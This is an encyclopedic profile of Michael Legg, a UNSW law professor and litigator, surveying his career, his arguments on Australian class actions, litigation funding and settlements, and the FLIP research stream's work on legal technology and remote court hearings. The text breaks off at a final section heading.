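# Michael Legg: UNSW professor of civil litigation and legal technology

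## Who is Michael Legg, and how did he come to combine legal practice with a chair at UNSW?

Michael Legg is an Australian lawyer and a professor of law at UNSW Sydney (the University of New South Wales), where he directs the Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession. His UNSW staff page, *Professor Michael Legg*, lists complex litigation as one of his two fields, including class actions and cases brought by regulators. The other is the effect of technology, especially artificial intelligence, on lawyers and courts. He also practises as a litigator, and most of his known clients are large companies defending cases.

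Several of Legg's textbooks are about civil procedure, the rules courts use to run non-criminal cases from the first filing to judgment or settlement. A class action, known in Australian statutes as a representative proceeding, is one lawsuit that a representative brings for many people with similar claims. Those people, called group members, do not run the case themselves. In litigation funding, an outside company pays the costs of a lawsuit in return for a share of any money recovered.

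*Shareholder Class Actions in Australia* (Legg, 2008) starts from the premise that a rational person sues only if the expected recovery exceeds the cost of suing. A shareholder who has lost a few thousand dollars cannot sensibly sue a listed company alone, but thousands of such shareholders can sue together if a funder pays the costs. The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended a class action procedure in 1988, and the federal Attorney-General put the bill to Parliament in 1991. By Legg's account, shareholders began to use the procedure regularly only from about 2004, and by 2008 they accounted for seven in ten new class actions. Legg was then a litigator at a large Sydney firm, so the field was growing as he made his career in it.

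### Accounting, law and a thesis on telephone prices

Legg earned an honours degree in commerce at UNSW in 1993, and a Master of Commerce and a law degree (LLB) there in 1996, according to Jones Day, the American law firm where he now holds a post. Both commerce degrees were in accounting, and his early writing reflects that training. The first article on his UNSW publication list, from 1996, concerns misleading conduct in prospectuses, the documents companies use to offer shares to the public. In 2005 and 2006 he wrote about auditors' duty to report to the corporate regulator and their criminal liability under the rules on independence.

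He then earned a Master of Laws at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2001, with financial help from its law school. His paper *Verizon Communications, Inc. v. FCC* (Legg, 2004) drew on the thesis he wrote there under Professor Howard Shelanski. It dealt with the price that established American telephone companies may charge rivals for using their networks. A 1996 statute tied this price to "cost". The regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, interpreted that as the cost of a hypothetical, maximally efficient network, regardless of what the companies had actually spent. The Supreme Court upheld this interpretation in 2002, applying a doctrine under which judges accept a regulator's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

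Legg objected that a vague statute and deferential judges left the regulator in control of an important piece of economic policy with little accountability. He wanted Congress to deal with pricing in more detail. If it didn't, he expected the telephone companies to turn to the constitutional ban on taking private property without just compensation, because judges don't owe the regulator the same deference on a constitutional guarantee. Telephone pricing has little to do with class actions, but the doctorate he finished fifteen years later was on a similar subject to the question of how far to rely on a public regulator and what else might do the job.

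### Law firms and cases

Legg was first admitted to practise in New South Wales in 1998 and joined the New York bar in 2002, according to *Michael James Legg*, his entry in Martindale's lawyer directory. The entry also lists admissions to the Federal Court and High Court of Australia and to the federal trial courts for the Southern and Eastern Districts of New York.

According to the notes under his older articles, Legg worked at two Sydney firms. He was an associate at Gilbert + Tobin in May 2004 and a senior associate at Clayton Utz by 2007, a post he still held in 2008. He was also a member of the New York bar by 2007, when he asked in *The United States Deposition* whether Australian courts should adopt the American practice of questioning witnesses under oath before trial.

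UNSW says Legg has worked for "leading Australian and US law firms" but doesn't name them. Because Jones Day is an American firm, the phrase doesn't necessarily mean he worked in the United States. If he did, it was most likely between his Berkeley degree in 2001 and his Gilbert + Tobin post in 2004.

When Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher, made Legg a journal editor in 2018, it listed among his cases the successful defence of a Fortune 500 company (one of the largest American companies by revenue) against "novel class actions" in the state courts of West Virginia and Texas. The publisher did not name the company or the product or conduct at issue. Legg published an article in 2003 on proving the cause of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, and another in 2004 on a mass asbestos trial in West Virginia, but no public source connects either article to the class actions.

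The same announcement gives two Australian examples. One is a set of class actions by travel agents alleging misleading conduct and breach of contract. The other is the defence of cartel proceedings, in which the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission accuses competitors of colluding, for instance by fixing prices. Jones Day adds that he has represented clients in investigations and proceedings by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator. It lists his class action clients as major banks, an international airline, a multinational chemical corporation and a global technology company. The airline may well have been the travel agents' opponent, though neither account connects the two.

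These clients are on the defendants' side. The one clear exception is his advice to institutional investors, such as banks and hedge funds, on whether to join shareholder class actions and on what terms to deal with funders. This background is relevant when weighing his views on class actions, though it doesn't settle whether they are right.

Practice did not end when academic life began. In June 2026 his title at the firm was still Of Counsel, according to Jones Day's *Michael Legg Ph.D*, the firm's profile of him. American firms use the title for a lawyer with a continuing tie to the firm who is neither a partner nor an associate. Under the heading "Experience" the firm sets out three matters:

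- the defence of Jaguar Land Rover in a consumer class action over alleged defects in the DPF systems of some of its vehicles (the filters that trap soot from diesel exhaust);
- the defence of the former chairman and non-executive directors of Nuix, a listed company, against ASIC's claim that they broke the law on market disclosures;
- the defence of a former chief executive of a metals and mining company, also against ASIC.

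In each of these, the firm describes its own work ("Jones Day is defending", "Jones Day represents") without specifying what Legg did, so it would be a mistake to credit them to him personally. It is also unclear from the profile how much he practises now. It still cites the 2011 edition of his book on case management and the 2018 edition of his annotated class actions statutes, both since superseded, so nobody seems to have revised that part for some years.

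UNSW's figure of "25 years of experience as a legal practitioner" also needs caution. In 2018, twenty years after Legg's first admission, Thomson Reuters put his experience at "over 20 years". Both totals must therefore include his time as an academic, not just full-time work in a firm.

### The move to UNSW

No public profile gives the year in which UNSW appointed him. In 2008 he signed as a Clayton Utz lawyer and mentioned no university post. By 2011 he had co-written a student text on civil procedure in New South Wales, and in 2012 he published a chapter on teaching complex litigation through real-life case studies, which suggests he was teaching by then. A reasonable guess is that UNSW appointed him between 2008 and 2012.

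Legg was an associate professor when Tilley, in *Call to review class actions*, reported a talk he had given to an insurance lawyers' seminar. The article is undated, but it discusses a court decision of 23 December 2014, so it was written then or later. He was a full professor by June 2018, because Thomson Reuters used that title in an announcement that described a book due that month as forthcoming.

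From the outside, it seems Legg could make the move because he had been publishing like an academic for years. UNSW lists 23 journal pieces by him from 1996 to 2008, including two book reviews. He wrote about patents, telecommunications, legal privilege, Guantanamo detainees and reparations for Indigenous Australians before focusing on shareholder claims around 2007. He published eight more pieces in 2009, mostly on class actions, funding or the regulation of investments.

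Legg's work on legal technology seems to have grown out of his work on litigation. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, a stage called discovery, and when there are millions of documents the parties need a cheaper way to read them. Legg wrote about cutting the cost of discovery in 2014 and about predictive coding, in which lawyers label a sample of documents and software uses the labels to predict which of the rest are relevant, in 2017. In these years he also wrote about online courts and evidence from internet-connected devices. He chaired a review of what UNSW's law school should teach about technology, according to a speaker's biography, the Law Society of NSW's *Professor Michael Legg* (2020). He went on to direct the Future of Law and Innovation in the Profession (FLIP) research stream and later the centre he runs today.

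### A doctorate after the chair

Legg became a professor before he received his PhD from the University of Melbourne. Jones Day dates the degree to 2019. Neither the firm nor UNSW gives the title of the thesis.

His thesis very probably became his 2022 book, *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*. Legg does not say so in the introduction, but he calls the book "the thesis" in several places. The dates also fit. In September 2015 he applied for ethics approval to interview people, and the main analysis covers the law as it stood at the end of 2017, two years before the degree. At least one chapter must be newer, since it follows changes in the law and in enforcement up to 2021.

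The book deals with continuous disclosure, the duty of a listed company to tell the market promptly about anything likely to move its share price. If a company breaches this duty, the regulator, ASIC, can act against it and shareholders can sue it. *Private v Public Enforcement*, an undated article from Legg's time as associate professor, had already described the regulator's options, from persuasion and warnings through fines to prosecution. For the book, he asked whether ASIC or class actions are better at deterring misconduct and compensating investors, and whether the two help or hinder each other.

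Legg studied four companies that had faced both ASIC action and class actions over continuous disclosure, namely Telstra, Multiplex, Centro and Leighton. For each, he combined documents with interviews of the main participants. Four cases are too few to establish a general success rate, and Legg did not seek a single answer to his questions, but he compared the four with all the publicly reported ASIC and class action cases on continuous disclosure. His scholarship and practice overlap unusually closely on this subject, since he has acted for companies in shareholder class actions and for clients whom ASIC was pursuing.

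### Offices and awards

Legg is a Fellow of the Australian Academy of Law. In 2018 he became co-general editor of the *Journal of Civil Litigation and Practice*, alongside Roderick Joyce QC. He sits on the Class Actions Committee of the Law Council of Australia, the profession's national body, and on the Federal Court's Class Actions Users Committee. He has also served on the Law Society of New South Wales' Future Committee and, in 2018, on the board of the Australian Pro Bono Centre.

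In 2018 Legg also directed the IMF Bentham Class Actions Research Initiative at UNSW. IMF Bentham was a litigation funder, and Legg was writing about how the law should treat such funders. Thomson Reuters mentioned the directorship but did not say whether IMF Bentham gave the initiative any money, or how much. With his work for defendants, the post gave Legg professional ties on both sides of the argument over litigation funding.

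Legg's UNSW research profile lists three awards. He won the university's Dean's Award for Impact and Engagement in 2016. In 2017 he was Academic of the Year at the Australian Law Awards, which the trade publication Lawyers Weekly runs. The judges chose him for his innovative teaching of technology and legal practice and his engagement with the profession, according to the Law Society of NSW's *Professor Michael Legg* (2021). In 2020 he won the general article or chapter category at the Australian Legal Research Awards.

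In 2026 the American company Relativity put him on its fifth annual list of "AI Visionaries", which named 20 people from law firms, large companies, universities, the media and government. UNSW's *Professor Michael Legg Named 2026 AI Visionary by Relativity* (2026) describes Relativity as "a leading legal data intelligence company". The company sells software to lawyers, including AI tools for reviewing documents, and it announced the list just before Legalweek, a large legal technology event in New York. The listing is evidence that he is well known in the industry, but it is a much weaker endorsement of his scholarship than the 2020 prize.

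## What has he argued about class actions, litigation funding and court procedure?

Most of Legg's writing on litigation deals with the problem that group members do not control a class action, while the lawyers and the funder who do control it have their own money at stake. An Australian class action covers everyone who fits its description unless they opt out, so some people may not know that they are part of one. The funder and the members both want a large settlement, but their interests conflict when it is divided, because the funder's commission comes out of what the members recover.

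In a 2018 settlement, McGraw-Hill Financial, a credit rating company, agreed to pay A$215 million to end six class actions for local councils and charities that had bought risky financial products. UNSW (2019) put this at about 90% of the total claim. The funder took A$92 million and A$20 million went to legal costs, which left the members with 43% of their losses. Slade (2023), in *Settlement of Australian Class Actions*, gives the funder's commission as 43% of the settlement, above the 30–40% that Legg had called typical in 2014. Legg complained that funders and lawyers were using the courts as "a money-making exercise".

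Besides defending companies, Legg directed the IMF Bentham research initiative at UNSW from 2016, for which the litigation funder paid A$160,000 over two years (UNSW, *Groundbreaking legal research to remove angst from class actions*, 2016; IMF Bentham, 2016). He had earlier written a report on conflicts of interest in funded cases for an American business lobby, the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform (*Litigation Funding in Australia*, 2012). He has also worked with the claimants' side, giving a talk on dividing up settlements with a principal of Maurice Blackburn, a claimants' law firm (IMF Bentham, *IMF Class Action Conference Overview*, 2017). The sponsorship doesn't seem to have softened his view of funders, since he made the "money-making" remark after it.

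### Settlements that nobody opposes

Unlike an ordinary settlement, a class action settlement must be approved by a judge as fair and reasonable, because it binds people who took no part in the bargaining. Legg (2014), in *Class Action Settlements in Australia*, examined the evidence the judge receives. The claimants' solicitor swears an affidavit covering ten factors, such as the risk of losing and the defendant's ability to pay more, and their barrister adds a confidential opinion. The defendant usually just supports the deal. Nobody tests the evidence, because both sides want the judge's approval.

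Group members can object to a settlement, but an objector bears the whole cost of objecting and shares the benefit with everyone else. Most object without a lawyer, and they almost never defeat a settlement. Legg's best example is the Storm Financial case, in which the settlement gave 35% extra to members who had helped to pay for the lawsuit. Members filed 28 objections, but only ASIC argued against the settlement in court, and it won on appeal. The appeal judges noted that the extra payment gave those members a 525% return on their contributions.

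Legg proposed four changes:

- The court, not the claimants' lawyers, should appoint the expert who checks the legal fees. In one case the law firm had used the same expert in at least four other class actions.
- The court should appoint a guardian, or "contradictor", to argue for the group members where they need one.
- Judges should stop suppressing the total settlement sum and the method of dividing it.
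- Judges should publish proper reasons. In the Centro case, claims worth an estimated A$1 billion settled for A$200 million, and the judgment approving this ran to 17 paragraphs without mentioning the sum.

The first change would cost almost nothing, because the court already relies on a single expert. A guardian would cost more, and Legg left the court to decide who would pay and instruct the guardian. His cases also don't show how often judges approve bad deals. In the class action over Vioxx, a painkiller, the judge himself refused a settlement that paid strong and weak claims alike.

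Three years later Legg argued for a stricter test of legal costs. Judges were asking whether fees were proportionate to the return the lawyers could reasonably expect when they did the work. Degeling, Legg and Metzger (2017), in *Submission to Victorian Law Reform Commission, Access to Justice*, wanted judges to compare the fees with what the members actually recovered, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the expected return. The submission quotes the main objection, which Justice Beach of the Federal Court had already made: a lawyer may sensibly spend 50 cents to recover an expected dollar, and a judge should not use hindsight. That objection seems right but incomplete. Legg's test is much easier to apply, but it would penalise lawyers for bad luck and could put them off difficult cases.

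Some of his ideas on settlements have since gained support. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Integrity, Fairness and Efficiency* (2018) recommended that judges be able to appoint a referee to assess legal costs before approving a settlement, and that administrators publish a report after paying out the money. Legg sat on the inquiry's academic panel, so its support isn't wholly independent. Mondaq's *Australian Federal Court Reforms Class Actions Settlement Practice* describes four decisions in which Federal Court judges also adopted or recommended substantial changes to the settlement process.

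Another problem is which individual claims members lose when a settlement binds them. The High Court decided in the Timbercorp case that a class action judgment does not affect individual claims that fall outside the common issues. The position is less clear for settlements because judges have reasoned in different ways, as Legg and Hickey (2019) point out in *Finality and Fairness in Australian Class Action Settlements*.

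### Duties of loyalty

Solicitors are fiduciaries, which means they must avoid conflicts of interest and take no unauthorised benefit from the client's trust in them. In *Fiduciary Obligations of Lawyers in Australian Class Actions*, Degeling and Legg (2014) concluded that the solicitor in a class action owes the same duties to group members who never hired the solicitor. Judges had assumed or suggested this in several earlier cases.

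Group members' interests differ. Seven people can start a class action if their claims arise from related circumstances and share one substantial issue, but the claims may otherwise vary. In the Vioxx settlement, paying people with weak claims would have reduced the money for people with strong ones. A solicitor with two ordinary clients can explain such a conflict and ask both to consent. Degeling and Legg argued that this is "virtually impossible" in a class action because the solicitor may not know who the members are. The solicitor's only other option is to define the group narrowly, which defeats the purpose of letting people with different claims share costs. A member who loses out might sue the solicitor, and the court would not readily reduce the compensation for any fault on the member's part.

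The reasoning is careful, but it leaves the solicitor with a duty that is almost impossible to perform. That could be a reason for Parliament to adjust the duty, or a sign that the full duty never applied to absent members.

Degeling and Legg extended the argument to funders in 2017. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current regulation of litigation funders and lawyers* cites them for the view that both funders and lawyers can owe fiduciary duties to all class members. Legg's 2012 report had explained that lawyers may protect claimants poorly against a funder because the funder can bring them far more work than any single claimant. The Australian commission responded with a rule barring solicitors from holding a financial interest in a funder that backs their own case.

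In 2023 the two wrote about undue influence in "book building", the practice of signing up group members to funding contracts. The law firm Maurice Blackburn had defended the practice to the Australian commission, saying that it makes members aware of the case early and, in shareholder claims, helps the lawyers estimate losses. Justice Lee of the Federal Court thought it tended to waste money.

### Competing class actions and certification

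By 2018 lawyers had started 513 class actions in Australia over 335 disputes, according to figures the Australian commission took from Vince Morabito, a professor at Monash University. When several firms sue over the same event, the defendant pays for several defences and the class members eventually pay for duplicated work. Legg (2009) discussed this problem in *Entrepreneurs and Figureheads*, after three class actions against Centro.

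His answer was certification, a hearing at which a court decides whether a case may go ahead as a class action. He argued for it in a 2018 article, and the 2017 submission with Degeling and Metzger sets out how it would work. The claimant would have to prove that the case met the existing legal requirements, and that he or she could represent the group "with diligence and undivided loyalty". If there were rival class actions, the judge would pick the best representative and stop or merge the other actions. The judge would compare the lawyers' experience and expected fees, the funder's terms, and whether the funder could pay the defendant's costs if the case failed.

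The submission also discussed a way around this. When a law firm lost the contest to run the American WorldCom class action, one of its lawyers persuaded some 65 investors to opt out and sue separately. Degeling and colleagues suggested still letting people opt out, but pausing such lawsuits until the class action had finished.

Both law reform bodies rejected certification in 2018. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Access to Justice* set out the three academics' case and then recommended against it. Most submissions opposed certification. Morabito saw no evidence that unsuitable claims were getting through, and the Supreme Court of Victoria reported that none of its regular class action judges wanted stricter entry rules. Opponents also said that in Canada the cost of certification made claims worth less than C$20 million in total unlikely to go ahead. The Australian commission was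 also "unpersuaded", noting that Canada was considering whether to abandon its certification procedure and that Australian judges already managed these cases closely before trial.

The objection about cost is hard to answer. Legg said he wanted something cheaper than the American version, but everyone has a reason to fight hard at a hearing that decides who controls a valuable lawsuit.

He had more success with the idea behind the proposal. The Australian commission recommended that normally only one class action should proceed for each dispute, with the judge choosing it. It first proposed that judges halt the others. Legg and Metzger replied that judges should also be able to combine cases that only partly overlap, and the commission agreed. Claimants' lawyers and many funders disliked the scheme. Maurice Blackburn warned of a winner-takes-all contest at a stage when the judge has little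 information, and IMF Bentham argued that two or three class actions were better for a defendant than hundreds of individual claims. The commission did not expect that many individual claims, given the cost of suing alone. It also noted that competition to run a case against AMP, a financial company, had already lowered the commissions charged.

When the AMP dispute reached the High Court in 2021 as *Wigmans v AMP*, the judges held that a court may choose between competing class actions without favouring the one filed first. This weakened the practical case for certification, since judges could now do much of what Legg wanted without it. New Zealand's Law Commission, however, recommended certification in 2022, according to Scoop's *A new Class Actions Act should be developed*, though nothing links that recommendation to Legg.

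The evidence that he has influenced judges is weaker. Thomson Reuters said in 2018 that judges of the Federal Court and the supreme courts of New South Wales and Victoria had cited him, but it did not name any of the judgments.

### Common fund orders

A funder normally earns commission only from people who sign a contract with it, so other group members could benefit without paying. Judges first dealt with this through equalisation orders. The court takes from each unsigned member the amount they would have paid in commission and shares it among the whole group. The funder gets no more than its contracts provide. A common fund order makes every group member, signed or not, contribute to the commission at a rate the court approves.

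Suppose a case settles for A$100 million, members with half the claims by value have signed at 30%, and there are no legal costs.

| | Funder gets | Signed members keep | Unsigned members keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | A$15m | A$35m | A$50m |
| Equalisation order | A$15m | A$42.5m | A$42.5m |
| Common fund order at 25% | A$25m | A$37.5m | A$37.5m |

The common fund order has the lower rate but costs the group A$10 million more, because the funder collects from twice as many claims. The order is cheaper than equalisation only if its rate is below the contract rate multiplied by the share of claims signed up. Here that threshold is 15%. If members with 90% of the claims had signed up, the threshold would be 27%, and the 25% order would save the group A$2 million.

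Funders and claimants' lawyers reply that without such orders there might be no case for the unsigned members to join. The Federal Court's appeal bench reasoned similarly in 2016, when it approved an early common fund order in *Money Max v QBE*. It said a funder that can charge everyone has less reason to back a lawsuit limited to people who have signed. Shine Lawyers, a claimants' firm, told the Australian commission that the orders could attract funding for claims of A$30 million or less. Others told the commission that the orders encouraged competing class actions, because a funder no longer had to sign up many members first.

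In his 2014 article, Legg also questioned whether courts had the power to make equalisation orders. He objected that unsigned members had to pay whatever rate others had agreed to, without any check by a judge. In the title of a 2011 article he called for "a Legislative Common Fund Approach", and in 2017 he, Degeling and Metzger asked for a clear power to set funders' fees. They said the fee should reflect the funder's risk and be proportionate to the result. They were wary of a fixed cap because a limit of 50% might become the usual charge.

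His preference for legislation looked sound after the High Court decided *BMW Australia v Brewster* in 2019. The court held, by five judges to two, that courts could not make common fund orders at the start of a case under their general power to ensure that justice is done in the proceeding, because that power did not extend to making a lawsuit attractive enough for a funder to back. The Australian commission had recommended in 2018 that courts be given an express power to make the orders. *Brewster* did not settle whether courts could make them at the end of a case, and Legg returned to the subject in a 2021 article on their future.

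In *Kain v R&B Investments* (2025), the High Court held that the Federal Court can make a common fund order for a funder when the court approves a settlement or gives judgment. The Federal Court cannot make one that pays the claimants' solicitors a share of the money. A judge could therefore make the 25% order in the example, but only once the A$100 million was known. That fits Legg's test of proportion to the result, though it gives funders less certainty when they decide whether to back a case.

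Legg and Metzger suggested letting lawyers charge a percentage of the amount recovered, but only in class actions. The Australian commission recommended this, subject to the court's permission. Legg thought it could bring costs down, which he admitted was "a little counterintuitive". After *Kain*, the Federal Court could allow such fees only if legislation permitted them. Victoria has permitted them in its Supreme Court since 2020.

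### Saving time and keeping trials fair

Legg and Boniface wrote about *Aon v Australian National University* (2009) in 2010, according to UNSW's list of his publications. In that case, the High Court strongly endorsed case management, in which judges as well as the parties control the pace and cost of a lawsuit. The university had asked to add a substantially new claim after the trial had begun, and the court held that the trial judge should not have allowed it. An offer to pay the other side's wasted costs was not enough, because delay also harms opponents and other people waiting for the court.

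In 2014 Legg asked whether saving time can make a trial less fair. The question is difficult when class actions compete, because choosing one case early saves money but means the judge must choose before seeing most of the evidence. Delay can also harm group members, who told the Australian commission that waiting a year for later cases to catch up made them want to settle quickly and on poor terms.

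In his article on settlements, Legg accepted that a judge may have to shorten the analysis when a defendant is insolvent or a case settles in the middle of a trial. But he did not think these practical pressures should override open justice and reasoned judgments.

### Do class actions compensate and deter?

Legg judges a settlement by the share of losses it recovers. By that measure Centro, then Australia's largest shareholder settlement, was a poor one. He told Tilley that it recovered only about 20 cents in the dollar, against 60 to 80 cents in the cases against Aristocrat, a gambling machine maker, and Multiplex, a builder. These figures are before lawyers and funders take their share. The Australian commission found that group members received a median of 51% of shareholder settlements in 2013–2018. At that rate, a settlement that recovered 80 cents in the dollar would leave group members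 with about 41 cents.

He also had doubts about whether class actions deter misconduct. Insurance covered A$100 million of Aristocrat's A$144.5 million settlement, and a company has less to fear if its insurer pays most of the bill. IMF Bentham told the commission that funded class actions had an "undoubted deterrent effect" and added to the work of regulators. The claim about regulators is easier to accept than the one about deterrence, because a private lawsuit can compensate people whom a regulator has left without a remedy, while its effect on how companies behave is much harder to measure.

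In 2016 Legg compared regulators, class actions and out-of-court schemes for financial consumers, and his 2022 book compared ASIC with shareholder class actions. Regulators can get refunds to customers without a funder taking a share. The commission recommended a review of regulators' powers to secure this kind of redress, though such schemes depend on the regulator choosing to act.

In 2025 Legg and Chamberlain examined the same two questions, compensation and deterrence, in class actions for mass torts, where negligence injures many people. These cases matter most in Victoria, where they made up 25 of the 85 class actions filed in the Supreme Court by 2018, against 15 of 402 in the Federal Court by May 2017. Dividing the money is especially slow because each person's injury is different. The Victorian commission estimated that this stage can take about half the life of a mass tort case,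 compared with about a fifth for shareholder claims. A simple formula would pay people sooner but treat different injuries alike, which is why the Vioxx settlement failed.

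## What did the FLIP research stream do under his leadership, and what followed it?

Legg's research on the legal profession grew out of an inquiry by the Law Society of New South Wales, which represents the state's solicitors and helps regulate them. In 2016 the society set up a Future Committee to find out how the profession was changing. Its inquiry into the Future of Law and Innovation in the Profession (FLIP) began that May. The society's president, Gary Ulman, got the idea at a conference the year before, as Bullock reported in *Legal profession commission of inquiry underway* (2016). More than 100 people gave evidence on eight topics, according to the Law Society's *About FLIP*.

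Legg was the inquiry's academic member and wrote its material on higher education, according to UNSW Law's *Academic of the Year*. The committee's *FLIP Report 2017*, which the Law Society published in March 2017, found that clients expected lawyers to use technology competently, but that some lawyers understood it much better than others. It also found that consumers were using cheap, partly automated legal services online, and that nobody had established how good the legal information was. In *Tech-fluency critical for job-readiness* (2018), Legg told Coade that companies' in-house lawyers wanted value for money from outside firms, not the lowest price.

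In November 2017 the Law Society and UNSW set up the FLIP stream to research the questions the report had raised. Legg said in UNSW's *New innovation and technology hub to tackle the future of law* (2017) that the society would pay A$250,000 a year for five years. The total is A$1.25 million, and the yearly amount is about three times that of the IMF Bentham sponsorship. The stream was part of a larger UNSW research hub on technology and law, which the law firm Allens sponsored.

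Legg's deputy in the stream was Justine Rogers, a senior lecturer in legal ethics, and the full-time research fellow was Felicity Bell, an expert in family law and professional ethics.

### Guides for solicitors

Each year the team researched one topic and explained it to solicitors, mostly in introductory guides that the Law Society published as "primers". The first topic, in 2018, was AI and the legal profession. The second was change leadership, for which Rogers and Bell interviewed people who had led change in the profession and presented the results in a webcast and a guide.

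The 2020 topic was the sustainability of law and lawyers, including whether law firms could stay profitable. One guide introduced legal design, which means planning legal services and documents around the people who use them. Legg wrote another on fees. Law firms had relied on hourly billing for at least 30 years, but competition, client demand and technology were pushing some of them to try other methods. He explained how each method worked, along with its advantages and disadvantages, and asked whether a bias towards the billable hour was holding back alternatives that would suit some work better. Faster software makes that question more pressing, because lawyers who charge by the hour earn less when they finish sooner. Fixed prices are hard to set in litigation because neither side can predict how much work the opponent will cause.

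In 2021 the stream studied how firms deliver legal services. The researchers interviewed 24 partners or their delegates at legal practices that described themselves as innovative. They asked how a firm's business structure supported its strategy, what beliefs lay behind its service to clients, and what it offered its own lawyers. The interviewees talked about pricing, communication and legal advice as well as new technology, and said they wanted a workplace culture that supported their staff. The interviews are useful evidence of what the leaders of such firms believe, but weak evidence that clients get a better or cheaper service, because the researchers did not interview clients or compare these firms with ordinary ones.

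The last topic, in 2022, was trust. The guide dealt with keeping clients' trust online and managing staff who work partly from home.

The Law Society has an interest in solicitors' livelihoods, and the guides mostly cover change from the solicitor's perspective. That suits their purpose, but a client might want another opinion on whether fee arrangements described as a "win-win" benefit both sides.

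### Remote hearings

The stream's most substantial research on courts was partly due to lucky timing. Its 2020 topic already included online courts when the pandemic arrived, according to the Allens Hub's *The courts and the pandemic* (2020). By 23 March 2020, Australia had closed most of its court buildings and moved hearings online, except for jury trials already under way.

Legg and Song explained in *The Courts, the Remote Hearing and the Pandemic* (2021) that earlier research was of limited help in understanding fully remote hearings, in which nobody is in the courtroom. Courts had used video links for decades, but nearly always in "semi remote" hearings, where the trial took place in a courtroom and one or more people, usually a witness, appeared from elsewhere. Early studies had found that children who gave evidence by video link were less unhappy and more forthcoming. That finding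 is a good reason to let a child testify from another room, but poor evidence about a trial in which the judge, the lawyers and every witness are on screen.

To get better evidence, Bell and Legg (2020), in *Survey of Australia's Federal Courts*, surveyed judges of the Federal Court, the Family Court and the Federal Circuit Court. The courts sent the invitation at the end of June 2020. The questionnaire took about ten minutes and covered the technology, changes to procedure, and whether judges had found it harder to keep hearings fair, public and impartial. Forty of about 150 judges replied, which is about 27%, although Bell and Legg give the response rate as about 33%.

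The judges were fairly positive about remote proceedings, giving them an average score of 72 out of 100 for success, according to the Allens Hub's *FLIP surveys courts on the experience of remote proceedings during COVID*. Most had no significant difficulty ensuring fairness, and very few worried about conveying their impartiality. They complained mainly about picture and sound. A majority wanted remote proceedings to continue after the pandemic, but most of that group wanted them only in certain circumstances, chiefly for short or procedural matters.

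Almost three-quarters of the judges did not reply, so the average could be well off if those who liked the technology were more likely to respond. A bigger problem is that judges can't easily tell whether a hearing felt fair to the people in it. Someone who could not hear properly, or could not speak privately to a lawyer, may not have told the judge. Bell, Legg and James Metzger later ran a similar survey of judicial officers in four New South Wales courts. Bell discussed the family law results separately in *'Part of the Future'* (2021), and the Law Society scheduled a session for Legg to discuss remote hearings after the pandemic, drawing on the survey.

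### What an online court has to keep

At a 2019 seminar for solicitors, reported by UNSW, Legg had contrasted the traditional values of the rule of law with "consumer values" such as being easy to reach and understand. He wanted technology to promote the second set without damaging the first. The pandemic gave him a test of this, and in *The COVID-19 Pandemic, the Courts and Online Hearings* (Legg, 2021) he argued that courts can embrace technology but must keep three essential features:

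- **Open justice** means that courts sit in public, so that anyone, including journalists, can see what judges do. There are exceptions, for instance to protect a witness.
- **Procedural fairness** means that each side knows the case against it and has a proper opportunity to answer it, put its own case and challenge the other side's evidence.
- **Impartiality** means that the judge applies the law without favouring either side or indulging personal preferences. In Australian law it must also appear so to a fair-minded observer.

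Online hearings remained reasonably open to the public. Bell, Legg, McIntyre and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Technology (and Other Measures) to Increase Court Capacity*, describe a shareholder class action in which the New South Wales Supreme Court showed the opening speeches on YouTube. The Federal Court usually required members of the public to ask for a link or telephone number. An online hearing can therefore have a larger audience than a courtroom, but only if people can find out about it and how to join.

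Fairness caused more disagreement, much of it about whether a judge needs to see a witness in person. In a class action against Ford, Justice Perram said that video made the witness seem about a metre away and let him read facial expressions much better than in court. In *Quince v Quince*, a dispute over allegedly forged share transfers, there were no documents to help settle who was telling the truth. Justice Sackar held that a trial by video would be unfair to the plaintiff, who had argued that the defendant's demeanour would be crucial.

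Legg's article cites a reason to doubt that demeanour matters so much. Brian MacKenna, a judge writing in 1974, questioned whether he could tell from a witness's manner or tone of voice whether the witness was truthful. If MacKenna was right, the loss from using video is smaller than many lawyers suppose. But Legg also notes a practical difficulty with Zoom, whose "raise hand" button is a poor substitute for a barrister's objection, which has to stop the witness from answering. He also cites an estimate by Perram, the judge who liked the view of the witness, that an online trial was 20 to 40% slower.

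On impartiality, Legg cites Celia Kitzinger, who described an early English remote hearing from the family's side. She felt there was an "unseemly and self-congratulatory" interest in its being the first of its kind. She also worried that seeing into other participants' homes could strengthen an impression that privileged people administer justice. The survey of judges was unlikely to pick up either concern.

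Bell and colleagues concluded that a fair hearing need not be in person, and that judges must consider the circumstances of each case. This is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the individual judge. Much of the favourable comment on remote hearings came from commercial cases with well-resourced lawyers. People in the family courts often have less money and more complicated problems, and no appeal court had given specific guidance on when a remote hearing was too difficult for them. In one such case, *Sayid & Alam*, the judge decided that a six-day remote trial would put a mother without a lawyer at too great a disadvantage.

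### What law students should learn

Legg finished his review of technology teaching at UNSW's law school in 2017. He recommended making technology and its effects a major theme of the degree, and asking every academic to consider how technology might change their course content, according to UNSW (2018). He proposed electives on advising start-ups, on legal practice, ethics and technology, and on introductory programming. He also wanted the school to formally recognise that students needed emotional intelligence, project management and legal analytics.

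Legg reasoned that a lawyer who relies on software must be able to challenge its results, for instance by looking for bias or incomplete data. Data scientists can help, but the lawyer needs to understand them well enough to ask the right questions. He expected technology to automate or eliminate some legal work, and thought universities might need new degrees for new kinds of legal job. His paper *New Skills for New Lawyers*, from about the same time, covered those who would still practise as solicitors and barristers, including in government and community legal centres.

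The review's effects are less clear. In January 2018 Coade reported only that UNSW would "consider" the new electives. A course in which students design legal apps had begun in 2017, before the report came out, so it can't be credited to the review. George Williams, then UNSW's dean of law, later wrote in *A new era for education* that changes to teaching were "not enough", because practitioners also wanted innovation in the training graduates must complete before they can practise.

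Almost a decade after the FLIP report, *Law schools, legal education and the future of the profession*, an article in Lawyers Weekly, said that Australian law schools had mostly responded "too slowly, too conservatively, and too late". It cited the report's call for teaching in technology, business and practical skills. Legg had been asking for much the same things since 2017, so the criticism applies more to the schools than to him, but it suggests that his recommendations had limited effect outside UNSW.

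### From the stream to the centre

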